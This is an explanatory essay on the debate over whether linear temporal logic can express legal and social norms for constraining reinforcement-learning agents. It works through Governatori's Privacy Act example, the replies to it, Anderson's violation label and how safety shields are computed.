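# Do the Limits of Temporal Logic Matter for Constraining Learning Agents?

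## How a rule about behaviour differs from a norm

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how things change over time. A sentence such as "the lift doors never open between floors" can be translated exactly into such a language, and a computer can then check whether a lift's design obeys it. In 1977 Amir Pnueli proposed the best-known of these languages, linear temporal logic (LTL), for checking computer programs. More recently, researchers have used it to constrain agents that learn by trial and error, whose behaviour nobody has written out in advance.

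Many of the rules that people want learning agents to follow come from law, manners or company policy, and these work differently from a specification for a lift. Such a rule stays in force after someone breaks it, and that person may owe a fine or an apology. Someone in authority can also grant an exception. LTL has no built-in vocabulary for any of this, and researchers disagree about how much this matters.

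### A learning agent and its trace

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn high total reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes this process as a loop. The agent observes its situation and picks an action, the environment moves to a new situation, often partly by chance, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Training aims at a high *return*, the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, … are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training produces a *policy*, a mapping from situations to actions.

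One common method is Q-learning, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses as the basis for an agent that follows norms. The agent keeps an estimate of the return it can expect from each action in each situation. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available.

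Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel and loses 1 for every step. The pavement route takes eight steps, and the route across somebody's private garden takes three. Ignoring the discount, the first is worth 2 points and the second 7, so training will teach the robot to cross the garden. The learning has worked correctly, but the reward takes no account of gardens.

To state a rule about gardens, a designer needs *labels*, which are yes-or-no statements about a situation, such as "in a private garden" or "invited by the householder". A labelling function assigns each situation the set of labels true in it. A *trace* is the sequence of situations the robot passes through, each described by its labels. In part of a trace, for example, the robot might be on the pavement, then in a garden, then on the pavement with its entry reported. LTL treats traces as endless because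 its first users cared about systems that are meant to keep running. For a task that stops, the designer can repeat the last situation for ever.

### What a formula does to traces

LTL starts from labels and the ordinary connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). A bare label is true of a trace if it holds in the first situation. Four operators then reach into the future:

- **X p**, "next p": p holds at the next moment. The traffic light is amber now and will be red at the next change.
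- **F p**, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later moment. The kettle will boil.
- **G p**, "always p": p holds now and at every later moment. The smoke alarm has power all the time.
- **p U q**, "p until q": q holds at some moment, and p holds at every moment before it. The passengers stay seated until the plane has stopped. The plane does have to stop, because the standard "until" is false of a trace on which q never comes.

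Operators can be nested. One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever someone opens it. If the trace records one situation per second, a formula for this is G(opened → (X open ∧ X X open ∧ X X X open)). For the robot, G(garden → invited) is true of a trace if the robot has an invitation in every situation where it is in a private garden.

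A formula therefore divides traces into two sets, those that make it true and those that make it false. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) builds its account of LTL on this idea. In ordinary LTL, every infinite trace belongs to exactly one of the two sets, so a formula cannot mark a trace as acceptable but not as good as it might have been.

A rule is a *safety specification* if every trace that breaks it has a finite beginning whose every possible continuation also breaks it. "The water in the tank never falls below one litre" is a safety specification, because once the level has dropped below a litre, nothing later can undo the breach. The valve rule and G(garden → invited) are also safety specifications. Because a breach shows up at a definite moment, a machine can watch for it and step in just beforehand. A *shield* does this by removing or replacing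 unsafe actions, and it is computed from a safety specification and a model of the environment.

A finite observation can confirm a demand that something eventually happens, but can never refute it. F delivered is confirmed as soon as the robot delivers the parcel. If the robot has not delivered it by Friday, the formula is not yet false, because the robot may deliver on Saturday. Amjad and colleagues show that no finite observation can settle either way the rule that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement, G(request → F acknowledged), so a monitor would never reach a verdict. Adding a deadline, as in "Acknowledge within three steps", makes the rule a safety specification, because a breach is plain at the fourth step.

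The literature does not use the term "safety fragment" consistently. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to all formulas built without U, which allows F and therefore requirements that no finite beginning can refute. Shields depend on the definition by finite beginnings.

### What a norm adds

A *norm* is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission. It concerns what ought to happen or is allowed to happen, and doesn't determine what will happen. *Deontic logic* is the family of logics with operators for these notions. In the traditional scheme, the obligation operator is enough to define the other two, since something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory.

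Logicians modelled obligation on necessity, but whatever is necessarily true is true, while what is obligatory may not happen. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) puts it, "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen." *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) draws the same contrast in terms of consistency. If a design document fixes a robot's top speed at six kilometres an hour and a log shows it doing nine, the two contradict each other and one must be wrong. If the rules forbid the robot to enter gardens and the log shows it in a garden, the log records a violation but doesn't contradict the rules. Norms are *violable*, meaning that an agent can break them while they remain in force.

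Suppose the robot's operator gives it three norms:

1. The robot must not enter a private garden.
2. If the householder has invited it in, it may enter.
3. If it has entered a garden wrongfully, it must leave at once and report the entry.

The first is a plain prohibition, and Neufeld and colleagues' definition of a violation fits it well. In their definition, a situation violates the obligation "p, whenever q" if q is true there and p is not, and a trace violates it if it contains such a situation.

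The second norm is a permission, and "permission" has two senses. The robot may use the pavement because nothing in the operator's list mentions it. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, follow an older tradition in calling this a *weak permission*, the absence of a prohibition. The invitation gives a *strong permission*, an explicit one that acts as an exception to a prohibition. Their example is a building-site sign reading "No admittance. Authorised personnel only", where the authorisation would make no sense without the ban it lifts. Such a ban is *defeasible*, meaning that it holds by default but gives way to a stronger rule or an exception.

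Alcaraz describes two ways to read an exception. On the first, the original duty keeps some force, so acting on the exception still counts as a violation in a less than ideal situation. On the second, the exception suspends the duty, so there is nothing to violate. The garden case fits the second reading, since a robot that a householder has waved in has done nothing that needs excusing. It would also do nothing wrong by staying on the pavement. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, nobody can violate a permission. A permission alone therefore doesn't make any trace a violation, so it fits awkwardly into a formalism that works by sorting traces.

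The third norm is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, which comes into force when another obligation is violated. Such obligations have caused deontic logicians a great deal of trouble. The classic case, from Roderick Chisholm in 1963, concerns Jones. He ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them. He does not go. These four statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through the natural ways of writing them in standard deontic logic, the field's benchmark system. One obliges Jones both to tell and not to tell, which the system treats as a contradiction. In the others, one of the four statements follows from another. So an "ought" operator does not by itself settle what to do after a breach, and LTL is not the only formalism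 in which this is difficult to express.

Some contrary-to-duty obligations provide *compensation*, meaning that fulfilling them makes up for the violation and leaves a result that is acceptable but less than ideal. In the fictional Privacy Act that Governatori uses as a test case, for instance, destroying unlawfully collected data without reading it excuses the collection. Others do not provide compensation. A driver who has knocked someone down must stop and help, but doing so does not make the collision acceptable.

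The distinction can determine whether the same conduct counts as compliance. Governatori and colleagues consider a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days or, failing that, pay with 5 per cent interest. Suppose she pays late, with the interest. If the contract contains two separate duties, she has met the second but violated the first, so overall she has not complied. If it contains one duty with a built-in fallback, which they write as "pay within seven days ⊗ pay 5 per cent interest", she has complied, though less well than if she had paid on time. The robot's third norm could be read in either way. The operator might accept a prompt exit and an honest report as compliance, or might regard them as the minimum required after a violation.

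In *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) tested a similar robot, a simulated arm that pushed a cube across a three-by-three grid. The centre cell was off limits unless a green sign lifted the ban. A cube that entered the centre illegally had to leave for the nearest legal cell, a duty they encoded as compensation with ⊗. Their law-abiding agent rejected every action it predicted would put the cube in an illegal cell, yet the cube stayed entirely clear of illegal cells in only 64.7 per cent of 400 runs. A version with perfect knowledge of the cube's position managed 93 per cent, so most of the shortfall came from misjudging where the cube was or would end up. A delivery robot near an unfenced lawn could easily make the same kind of error, so duties that begin after a breach would sometimes apply.

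### The question

The table sets the formula G(garden → invited) beside the three norms on four traces.

| What the robot does | G(garden → invited) | Under the three norms |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the pavement | True | No violation |
| Enters on invitation | True | No violation, because the permission lifts the ban |
| Enters uninvited, leaves at once and reports it | False | Violates the ban, then meets the duty that follows |
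| Enters uninvited and stays until evening | False | Violates the ban and the duty that follows |

The formula handles the invitation because it includes the exception as a condition. But it gives the last two traces the same truth value. Once the robot has entered one garden uninvited, the formula is false of the whole trace whatever happens next, so a second trespass an hour later does not change the result.

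A designer can tell those two traces apart with another formula, G((garden ∧ ¬invited) → X(¬garden ∧ reported)), which is true of the robot that leaves and reports and false of the one that stays. But this formula has the same form as "whenever someone presses the doorbell, the chime sounds next". It links one kind of situation to another without marking the first as a wrong or the second as a response to that wrong.

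A formula can pick out the traces that contain a wrongful entry, but it does not itself express that the entry was wrong, that the prohibition still holds afterwards, or what the robot is now obliged to do. Does an agent constrained by formulas lose anything as a result?

One view is that the limits of temporal logic do not matter for constraining learning agents, because a safety rule need only describe the forbidden behaviour accurately enough for a machine to prevent it. The opposing view is that agents working among people will break norms, be granted exceptions and have to repair breaches, so they must be able to reason explicitly about obligations and permissions.

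## The dispute over whether temporal logic can express norms

Governatori's case against temporal logic rests on one worked example, which he circulated in 2014 and published the next year at a conference on artificial intelligence and law. He aimed it at researchers who were using LTL to check whether business processes and groups of software agents complied with regulations. He thought they had never established that the logic was suitable for representing norms, and that until somebody did, their work was "a futile formal exercise".

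### The Privacy Act

The example is the fictional Privacy Act, which he modelled on Australian law. It has three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order authorising it.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

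The Act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Four labels cover the relevant facts: A for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for having a court order, and D for collecting medical information.

A company with no court order collects personal and medical information about its customers. It then realises that it had no right to the personal information and destroys it unread. Destroying the information excuses the company for collecting it but does not mean the collection was permitted, since permitted collection would need no excuse. So the ban on collecting medical information applied all along, and the company broke it.

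Governatori asked about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, about the case. All of them agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He admits that this is only a "pseudo empirical validation", since a court would have to settle the matter, but his critics also accept that the collection was illegal.

| Situation | Status |
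|---|---|
| Court order (C) | Compliant, with or without A and D |
| No court order, neither A nor D | Compliant |
| No court order, A and then B, no D | Weakly compliant, because B compensates for A |
| No court order, A without B | Not compliant |
| No court order, D | Not compliant, whatever else happens |

To express this in LTL, he wrote prohibitions with G, so "A is forbidden" becomes G¬A, "A never happens". By the traditional definition of permission, "A is permitted" then becomes ¬G¬A, which in LTL is equivalent to FA, "A eventually happens". Using F for permission follows from using G for prohibition, though it looks odd.

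His first attempt ran into two difficulties. When there is a court order, a flat ban G¬A contradicts the permission FA, so he had to move the exception into the condition of the ban, giving ¬C → G¬A. The duty to destroy the information was harder to express. Its natural condition is "A is forbidden and A happens", or G¬A ∧ A. No trace can satisfy this condition, because A would have to be both true now and false from now on, so the duty would never come into force.

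He therefore gave the compensation operator ⊗ a temporal definition. The formula φ ⊗ ψ is true if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. With this he arrived at four formulas:

- **N1**: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B). Without a court order, A is forbidden, and B compensates for a breach.
- **N2**: C → FA. With a court order, A is permitted.
- **N3**: G¬A → G¬D. If A is forbidden, so is D.
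- **N4**: FA → FD. If A is permitted, so is D.

On the company's trace there is never a court order. A and D happen together at one moment, B happens at the next, and none of them happens again. At the moment of collection, all four formulas are true:

- N1 is true because A happens and B follows.
- N2 is true because there is no court order, and an "if … then" with a false condition counts as true.
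- N3 is true for the same reason. Its condition is that A never happens, and A has just happened.
- N4 is true because A happens and so does D.

The formulas are also true at every other moment of the trace, so by Governatori's test for compliance the company has obeyed the Act.

The problem comes from N3, whose condition stands for "A is forbidden" but is true only if A does not happen. When the company illegally collects personal information, it makes the condition false, so the ban on medical information no longer applies.

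Governatori doesn't think this is peculiar to LTL. A situation in which a breach is followed by compensation is still legal in a sense, so a logic that counts something as permitted whenever it happens in at least one legal situation will count the breach as permitted. He says that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic, and conjectures that it arises in every logic that defines permission this way. That weakens the example as an argument for preferring deontic logic in general to temporal logic, though deontic logics that treat permission differently may avoid the paradox. In *No Time for Compliance* (2015), Governatori and Hashmi used a similar example against LTL-based tools for checking business processes.

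### Three formulas that classify the traces

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the example shows that one translation of norms into temporal logic fails, not that the logic cannot express norms. The translation equates "A is permitted" with "A will eventually happen", which does not mean the same thing.

It also wrongly classifies lawful conduct as a violation. An organisation that obtains a court order and then decides to collect nothing makes N2 false. One that lawfully collects personal information but has no interest in medical information makes N4 false. Both are fully compliant according to the table.

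Alechina and colleagues proposed to leave "permitted" untranslated and to describe the traces instead:

- **Fully compliant**: G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)). At every moment there is a court order, or there is no collection of either kind.
- **Weakly compliant**: F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D). At least one unauthorised collection of personal information takes place, destruction follows every such collection, and nobody collects medical information without a court order.
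- **Violating**: F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))). At some moment without a court order, somebody collects medical information, or collects personal information that is never destroyed.

Every trace falls into exactly one class. A trace is violating if, at some point when there is no court order, D happens or A happens without B following. Any other trace is weakly compliant if it contains an unauthorised A and fully compliant if it does not.

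The company's trace is not fully compliant, because A happens without a court order. It meets the first two conditions for weak compliance, since an unauthorised collection takes place and destruction follows, but it fails the third because D happens without a court order. This also makes the violating formula true, so the classification matches the lawyers' view.

This reply also deals with part of the difficulty about compensation. A single LTL formula cannot separate out a middle class of traces, but three formulas together can. The formulas do not rank the classes, so the designer must specify elsewhere, for example in a reward, that a weakly compliant trace is better than a violating one.

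The formulas would need one change before a shield could enforce them, because they let the company destroy the data "eventually", which sets no deadline. Alechina and colleagues remark that a real law would set a time limit, such as the next moment. Replacing FB with XB sets that limit. They also suggest that B would be better expressed as a pattern over time, "not read until destroyed", than as a label on a single situation.

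### Who does the legal reasoning

Governatori anticipated this reply. He concedes in his conclusion that he has refuted one formalisation and that LTL might still be able to represent the scenario. Somebody could work out all the traces that breach no norm and write a specification from them. He thought this would be useless, because "First humans have to perform the reasoning to determine which norms hold". He added that a system will always satisfy a specification derived from its own traces, so the check would be uninformative.

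Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act rather than from any particular company's records. A company's records can therefore fail the test, as the disputed trace does, so the charge of uninformativeness does not apply to the formulas.

The point about human reasoning does apply to the three formulas. Section 3 makes the collection of medical information depend on being *permitted* to collect personal information. The formulas replace the word "permitted" with C. Before writing them, the authors worked out that under this Act only a court order permits the collection, and that a later excuse does not amount to permission. The company's case depends on that legal question, and the formulas record the answer without the steps that led to it.

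This matters in practice when the law changes. If the legislature amends Section 1 so that a customer's consent also authorises collection, the effect of Section 3 changes too, although its wording stays the same. A designer would have to notice that the amendment extends to medical information, then replace C with "C or consent" in six places in the three formulas.

Still, people have to interpret the law for any formal system. To use the defeasible logic that Governatori favours, somebody must decide that Section 2 provides compensation and that a court order overrides the ban. A theorem prover can then derive from the rules that the ban on medical information is in force, whereas the person who writes the three formulas has to work that out beforehand. The objection therefore concerns how much of the reasoning a machine can do, and does not show that LTL misclassifies legal and illegal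 traces. Governatori has nevertheless kept to the stronger claim. In the abstract of a later talk, he argues that temporal logic either misses some aspects of normative reasoning or yields outcomes that conflict with those the law would lead us to expect.

### Explicit and implicit representation

In 2022 Neufeld and colleagues argued that the two sides meant different things by "representing" a norm, in which case both can be right. *Explicit representation* means constructing an LTL operator that behaves as "obligatory" does in deontic logic, and Governatori conjectured that nobody could do this. *Implicit representation* means writing a formula that describes the traces without violations, which is what Alechina, Dastani and Logan did.

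Neufeld and colleagues then set out to prove that explicit representation is impossible. They write O(p|q) for the norm "p is obligatory when q", and O(p, q) for the LTL formula that is supposed to represent it. The formula has to meet two requirements. It must directly represent the norm, and it must be true of a trace exactly when the trace complies with the norm. They also assume that there is at least one obligation with which at least one trace complies. Their Theorem 1 derives a contradiction:

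1. Take an obligation O(p|q) and a trace that complies with it. The formula O(p, q) is true of that trace.
2. Since O(p, q) represents "p is obligatory when q", its negation ¬O(p, q) should represent "p is not obligatory when q".
3. "p is not obligatory when q" is a permission to leave p undone. No trace can violate a permission, so the trace complies with this one as well.
4. The formula ¬O(p, q) is therefore also true of the trace.
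5. A formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same trace, so no such formula exists.

The proof relies on a difference between truth and compliance. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, but the same conduct can comply with a norm and with its negation. A robot that stays on the pavement complies with "you must keep out of gardens", and it would also comply with "you need not keep out of gardens", even though the two norms cannot both be in force.

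### What the proof assumes

The proof depends almost entirely on step 2, which takes the requirement that truth should match compliance, stated for obligations, and extends it to their negations. Someone who writes G(garden → invited) for the delivery robot need not accept that extension. The formula's negation, F(garden ∧ ¬invited), is true of the traces on which the robot trespasses, so it describes a breach rather than granting a permission.

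Alechina, Logan and Dastani (2018), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, take negation to separate the traces that obey a norm from the traces that violate it. A designer can use LTL to define either set, and each formula is the negation of the other. On that reading, the contradiction never arises, because no trace both obeys and violates the same norm.

The proof also contains no temporal operator and relies only on the fact that the negation of a true formula is false. The same argument would rule out any logic with ordinary negation in which the formula for a norm, including a permission, is true exactly when somebody complies with it.

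Standard deontic logic avoids this problem because it separates the truth of an obligation from compliance with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "p is obligatory" is true in a situation if p holds in all the situations that are acceptable from its standpoint, whether or not p holds in the situation itself. An LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, so its truth cannot depend on better traces the agent might have followed.

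So Theorem 1 establishes that no LTL formula can both be true exactly when an agent complies with an obligation and have a negation that works as the matching permission. This is a narrower claim than "LTL cannot express norms". A defender of purely descriptive rules can accept it, but doing so has a drawback.

One drawback is that logical operations on the formulas are no longer operations on norms. For example, negating G(garden → invited) does not lift the ban on entering gardens uninvited. It produces F(garden ∧ ¬invited), which the robot can satisfy only by trespassing at least once. To lift the ban, the operator has to delete the formula.

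Translating norms into temporal logic also loses explicit permissions. Every trace complies with every permission, so "the robot may enter the garden" and "the robot may use the lift" would both become formulas that are true of every trace. A machine can still check whether a step would violate the safety rule, which gives a usable weak permission. But it cannot distinguish a step that someone authorised from one that nobody considered.

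Some tasks don't require a logic that can express norms. In *Evaluating Compliance*, Chesani, Gavanelli and colleagues (2018) check records of events against a specification, for example in business processes and web services. They define a trace as compliant with a formula if the formula is true of it, and state that they "completely ignore normative concepts" such as obligations and duties. This is enough for an auditor with a finished log, who mainly needs to know which records break the rules.

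In their own work, Neufeld and colleagues use implicit representation in the form of a *compliance specification*, a temporal-logic formula true of exactly those traces that break no norm in a given set. The specification for the single obligation "p is obligatory when q" is G(q → p). They build a strong permission into the condition of the obligation it limits, so "p is obligatory, but may be left undone when q" becomes "p is obligatory when not q", which gives G(¬q → p).

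Somebody has to find all the exceptions before writing such a formula, a task they call tedious but not impossible. They also wrote an algorithm that generates compliance specifications from rules in a defeasible deontic logic, so a theorem prover can do much of the reasoning that Governatori said humans would have to do.

They add that LTL cannot describe every set of traces. For instance, no LTL formula using only the label p picks out exactly the traces on which p holds at every second moment, whether or not it holds at the moments in between. A rule about alternate days would need an extra label to keep track of the day.

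### Anderson's violation label

A much older idea falls between building an "ought" operator and merely sorting traces. In 1958 the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed defining obligation using ordinary logic and one special statement about sanctions. Smiley's *Relative necessity* summarises the proposal as saying that an action is forbidden if doing it entails a sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does.

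In symbols, with □ for "necessarily", the definition is

O p = □(¬p → s).

The statement s originally meant something like "the sanction has been invoked", and logicians also read it as "some normative demand has been violated". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson added the axiom ¬□s, which means that a violation is not inevitable. Without it, s could be necessary, and then every action and its opposite would be obligatory. According to Lokhorst's *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems* (2008), Anderson's 1967 version of the idea uses a constant V for "the violation" or "the bad thing" and relevant implication, a stricter form of "if … then".

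Researchers on multi-agent systems have adopted the same device. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a library where, under one rule, returning a book late counts as a particular violation and, under another, that violation leads to a fine.

For the delivery robot, a designer can add the label "violated" and write

G(violated ↔ (garden ∧ ¬invited)),

where ↔ means "exactly when". A trespass does not make this formula false. The formula is true of a trace on which the robot trespasses, provided that the label "violated" is true at the moments of trespass. The breach therefore no longer contradicts the rule, which is what Governatori required of a norm. The rule also continues to apply, and a second trespass an hour later receives its own mark.

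The duty to leave and report can now refer to the violation itself: G(violated → X(¬garden ∧ reported)). A designer who wants to rule out trespass altogether can add G¬violated, and the original formula G(garden → invited) then follows. A designer who expects some breaches can instead attach a penalty to the label, as some violation specifications do.

The same approach improves the formalization of the Privacy Act. The label "banned" means that collecting personal information is currently forbidden, and is defined by G(banned ↔ ¬C). Under the ban, A violates Section 1 and D violates Section 3. Each section has its own violation label, and B compensates only for a violation of Section 1. The company's trace then contains two violations. Destroying the information compensates for the violation of Section 1, but the illegal collection of medical information remains uncompensated.

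N3 went wrong because the company's own offence made "A is forbidden" false. The label "banned" depends only on the court order, so the offence doesn't change it. If the legislature later accepts consent as a ground for collection, the designer has to change one definition instead of six occurrences of C. Auxiliary labels therefore weaken Governatori's complaint somewhat, because they let plain LTL keep part of the Act's structure. But a person must still decide which violation B compensates for and fit every exception into the definition of "banned".

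Permission is harder to express in LTL. In Anderson's scheme, an action is permitted if it is *possible* to perform it without a violation. This depends on what the agent could do, but an LTL formula is evaluated on a single trace, which contains only what the agent actually does. The more expressive logic CTL\* has an operator E, meaning "there is a continuation on which". The CTL\* formula E X(garden ∧ ¬violated) is true if the robot can be in the garden at the next moment without committing a violation.

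*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) develops a temporal logic along Anderson's lines. In this logic, a norm forbids an agent to bring something about if doing so leads to a violation at every possible next step. The matching definition of obligation has the awkward consequence that two obligations with different deadlines cannot hold at the same time.

Philosophers also doubt that the reduction explains what an obligation is. If s means "some normative demand has been violated", the definition seems circular because it already contains the idea of a demand. Reading s as liability to punishment avoids the obvious circularity, but it is questionable whether every obligation can be defined that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the reduction's formal usefulness does not depend on the answer. A designer of learning agents can use the reduction without an analysis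 of obligation, as long as the label s is true at the right moments.

### Adding obligations and permissions to LTL

Another option is to extend the language itself. Dinesh, Joshi and colleagues (2008), in *Checking Traces for Regulatory Conformance*, did this in order to check the records of American blood banks against federal regulations. Two of the rules, in shortened form, are:

1. Except as specified in rule 2, every donation of blood or a blood component must be tested for hepatitis B.
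2. Donations of source plasma, a blood component, need not be tested for hepatitis B.

Judging whether a blood bank conforms only requires checking whether it tests every donation except source plasma. A single LTL-style formula can express this obligation and its exception, much as G(garden → invited) combines a ban with its exception.

Dinesh and colleagues advise against merging the statements into one obligation. The full version of rule 1 has six exceptions, which other statements qualify, and one statement can serve as an exception to several rules. The merged obligation can therefore be exponentially larger than the original set of statements. Other rules may also refer to the original statements. For example, one rule requires that any test for hepatitis B use a particular kind of kit, and this requirement applies only where rule 1 demands a test.

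Their language marks each statement as an obligation or a permission and allows one statement to refer to another. When a permission applies, the checker adds a note such as "by rule 2, this donation need not be tested" to that point in the record. An obligation can then have as one of its conditions that no such note is present.

In their example, a blood bank registers a donation of source plasma and then a donation of another kind. It tests the plasma, which it did not have to do, but not the other donation. The note from rule 2 exempts the plasma, but rule 1 still applies to the other donation, so the record does not conform unless the blood bank later tests that donation.

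The contradiction in Theorem 1 does not arise in this language, because obligations and permissions occur only at the top level of a statement and cannot be negated. Dinesh and colleagues imposed that restriction for simplicity and say there are several ways to remove it. A more serious limitation is that the language cannot directly express "required to allow" or "allowed to require".

*Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) lists several other combinations, including Normative Temporal Logic and Temporal Defeasible Logic. Normative Temporal Logic replaces a branching-time logic's operators for "on all paths" and "on some path" with operators for obligation and permission. Temporal Defeasible Logic adds rules that exceptions can override.

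References between rules make checking take more computation. To evaluate one, the checker may have to establish that a temporal formula follows from the attached notes. This problem is PSPACE-complete once the language includes "until", meaning that no efficient general method is known. Dinesh and colleagues found a condition, suggested by their study of the blood-bank regulations, under which tests that take much less computation suffice. On a finished record, a correctly merged formula would give the same result as the separate rules. The references are useful when a regulator changes one of the six exceptions and somebody has to update the specification.

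## The case that a safety rule need only describe forbidden behaviour

Even if no LTL formula behaves like "obligatory", that matters little for constraining learning agents. The delivery robot never has to negate G(garden → invited) or draw conclusions from it, because a separate component, the shield, keeps the robot within the allowed traces. The shield needs only a correct description of the forbidden traces. Similarly, a speed limiter keeps a van below 100 kilometres an hour even if the driver doesn't know the limit.

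On this view, a safety rule does not need the vocabulary that LTL lacks. Any action the shield does not block is permitted. This is only weak permission, but it is enough for a robot choosing its next step, which needs to know what actions are available and not who authorised them. The rule's conditions already cover known exceptions, such as an invitation. The rule also does not need to specify what an agent owes after a violation if the agent never commits one.

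The main alternative to a shield is to teach the rule through the reward. The robot earns 7 points if it crosses the garden and 2 if it keeps to the pavement, so a penalty of 4 for trespassing still leaves the garden route ahead, 3 to 2. A penalty of 6 reverses the order, but roadworks that add two steps to the pavement route would put the garden route ahead again. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) adds that a penalised agent may still act unsafely while it explores, and that nothing guarantees it will stop after training. A shield works from the first step of training, and its specification does not depend on the agent's goal.

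### From a formula to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues (AAAI 2018) compute the shield before training begins. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, and it must learn how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

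The construction has five steps:

1. An algorithm translates the formula into a *safety automaton*, a simple machine that reads the trace one situation at a time and enters a failure state when the trace breaks the rule. For G(garden → invited), one ordinary state and one failure state are enough. The valve rule takes more states, because the machine has to keep track of how long ago the valve last changed.
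2. The designer supplies a coarse model of the environment. It needs no probabilities, but it must include everything the environment might actually do. For the tank, the ranges of inflow and outflow are enough, and the heater can be left out.
3. The algorithm combines automaton and model into a *safety game* between the environment, which picks the next observation, and the agent, which picks the next action. The agent loses if the automaton ever fails. The game for the tank has 602 positions.
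4. The algorithm finds the *winning region*, the positions from which the agent can avoid failure for ever, whatever the environment does. It works backwards. It marks the failure positions, then every position where each of the agent's actions lets the environment reach a marked one, and repeats this until it finds nothing more to mark. The unmarked positions are the winning region.
5. During training and use, the shield allows an action only if every position that could follow lies in the winning region.

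The last step comes in two versions. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit several ranked actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

For the tank, the resulting shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and raise the level from 94 to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, since three seconds with the valve shut could drain 3. The designer specified only the forbidden outcomes, not the thresholds of 93 and 4, and the algorithm calculated how far ahead the agent has to act.

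### A car approaching an edge

Alshiekh and colleagues also mention a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. In a small numerical version, the car is d cells from the last safe cell and travelling at speed v. At each step it picks a new speed v′, which may differ from v by at most 1, and moves v′ cells. The rule is G¬over, "the car is never over the edge".

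Suppose the car picks v′ and then brakes as hard as it can. It moves v′ cells, then v′ − 1, then v′ − 2, and so on down to 0. The total is

v′ + (v′ − 1) + … + 1 = v′(v′ + 1)/2.

A choice is therefore safe only if d is at least v′(v′ + 1)/2.

| Cells left (d) | Speed (v) | New speed (v′) | Cells needed | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Allows |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Blocks |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Blocks |
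| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocks |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Blocks |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | Blocks |

With five cells left at speed 3, the car's only safe choice is to brake to 2. Holding speed 3 would leave it two cells from the last safe cell, not yet over the edge, but at that speed no choice from there is safe.

The backward search finds this in two rounds. A car on the last safe cell at speed 2 must move at least one cell, which takes it over the edge, so the first round marks that state. From two cells further back at speed 3, the hardest braking leads to the marked state and any other choice takes the car over the edge, so the second round marks this state too. A shield that starts inside the winning region keeps the car out of both states. If the car starts in one of them, the designer needs a fallback, such as full braking.

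After braking to 2, the car has three cells left, and the shield allows a speed of 1 or 2. The agent again chooses between them, and it can base the choice on time, fuel or comfort.

Now suppose the road may be icy, so that a moving car sometimes slides one cell further than intended. In the game, the environment decides when this happens. Each moving step may now use an extra cell, so the distance needed rises to v′(v′ + 3)/2. With four cells left at speed 3, braking to 2 needs three cells on a dry road but five on ice. A shield computed for a dry road would allow the car to brake to 2. If the car then slid on that step and the next, it would go over the edge despite braking as hard as it could throughout.

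### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. The first is correctness, which means that as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, no trace breaks the specification and the agent always has at least one action available. The second is *minimum interference*, which means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, taking it would carry a risk of a breach that no later choice could remove. An agent that picks only safe actions behaves exactly as it would without a shield.

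Minimum interference makes "whatever is not blocked is allowed" precise, and it depends on a special feature of safety specifications. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* that every safety specification that can be enforced has a unique most permissive controller. For example, if two sets of instructions each keep a car on the road for ever, an agent can switch between them at any moment and still stay on the road. The designer can therefore merge all safe instructions into one largest set, which is the most permissive controller.

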